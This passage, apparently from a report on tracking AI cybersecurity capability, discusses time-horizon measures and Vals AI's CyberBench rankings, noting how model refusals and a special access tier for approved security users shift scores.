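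Other groups, including Lyptus Research, have studied cyber time horizons, and Epoch AI took two of the easier tests in its index from Lyptus's work. Time horizons are probably the best available basis for a long series, because a tester can add longer tasks without changing the unit. However, someone has to pay experts to spend days on each new task.

### What ordinary access measures

Some outsiders test the models that any customer can use. Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, runs one such test, *CyberBench* (2026). It has 60 tasks in which the model must find, without any clues, an input that crashes a program, and 56 in which it must repair a known flaw. Vals AI uses the same agent software for every model, which removes one of the main problems with ExploitGym comparisons.

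The ranking from November 5, 2026, is a poor measure of hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, is 45th out of 48 with 41.07%. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model that OpenAI rates below Critical, is fifth with 76.25%. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, and Astra probably refused many of the tasks, since it spent only about four minutes on the average task, compared with 16 for Luna.

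Claude Opus 5.5 has two entries. The standard model scored 55.36%, and an entry marked "CVP", which appears to be a version for approved security users, scored 74.58%. Access therefore accounts for about 19 points, more than twice the gap between first and 20th place.

CyberBench needs no figures from developers, but its scores depend on what their safeguards allow. This makes the scores useful to a customer who wants to know whether a model will help with security work. A researcher tracking the growth of the underlying ability would have to separate refusals from genuine failures in each result. Changes to the test break the trend here too. Vals AI reran the models on version 1.1 with a stricter grader and no internet access, and warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones.

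Models that mostly cooperate have similar scores. The top 20 entries are between 72% and 80%, and one of them, MiMo V2.6 Flash, costs about five cents per task. This supports Epoch AI's view that many models are already good at finding flaws. The test doesn't cover turning flaws into working attacks, where the strongest models differ most.
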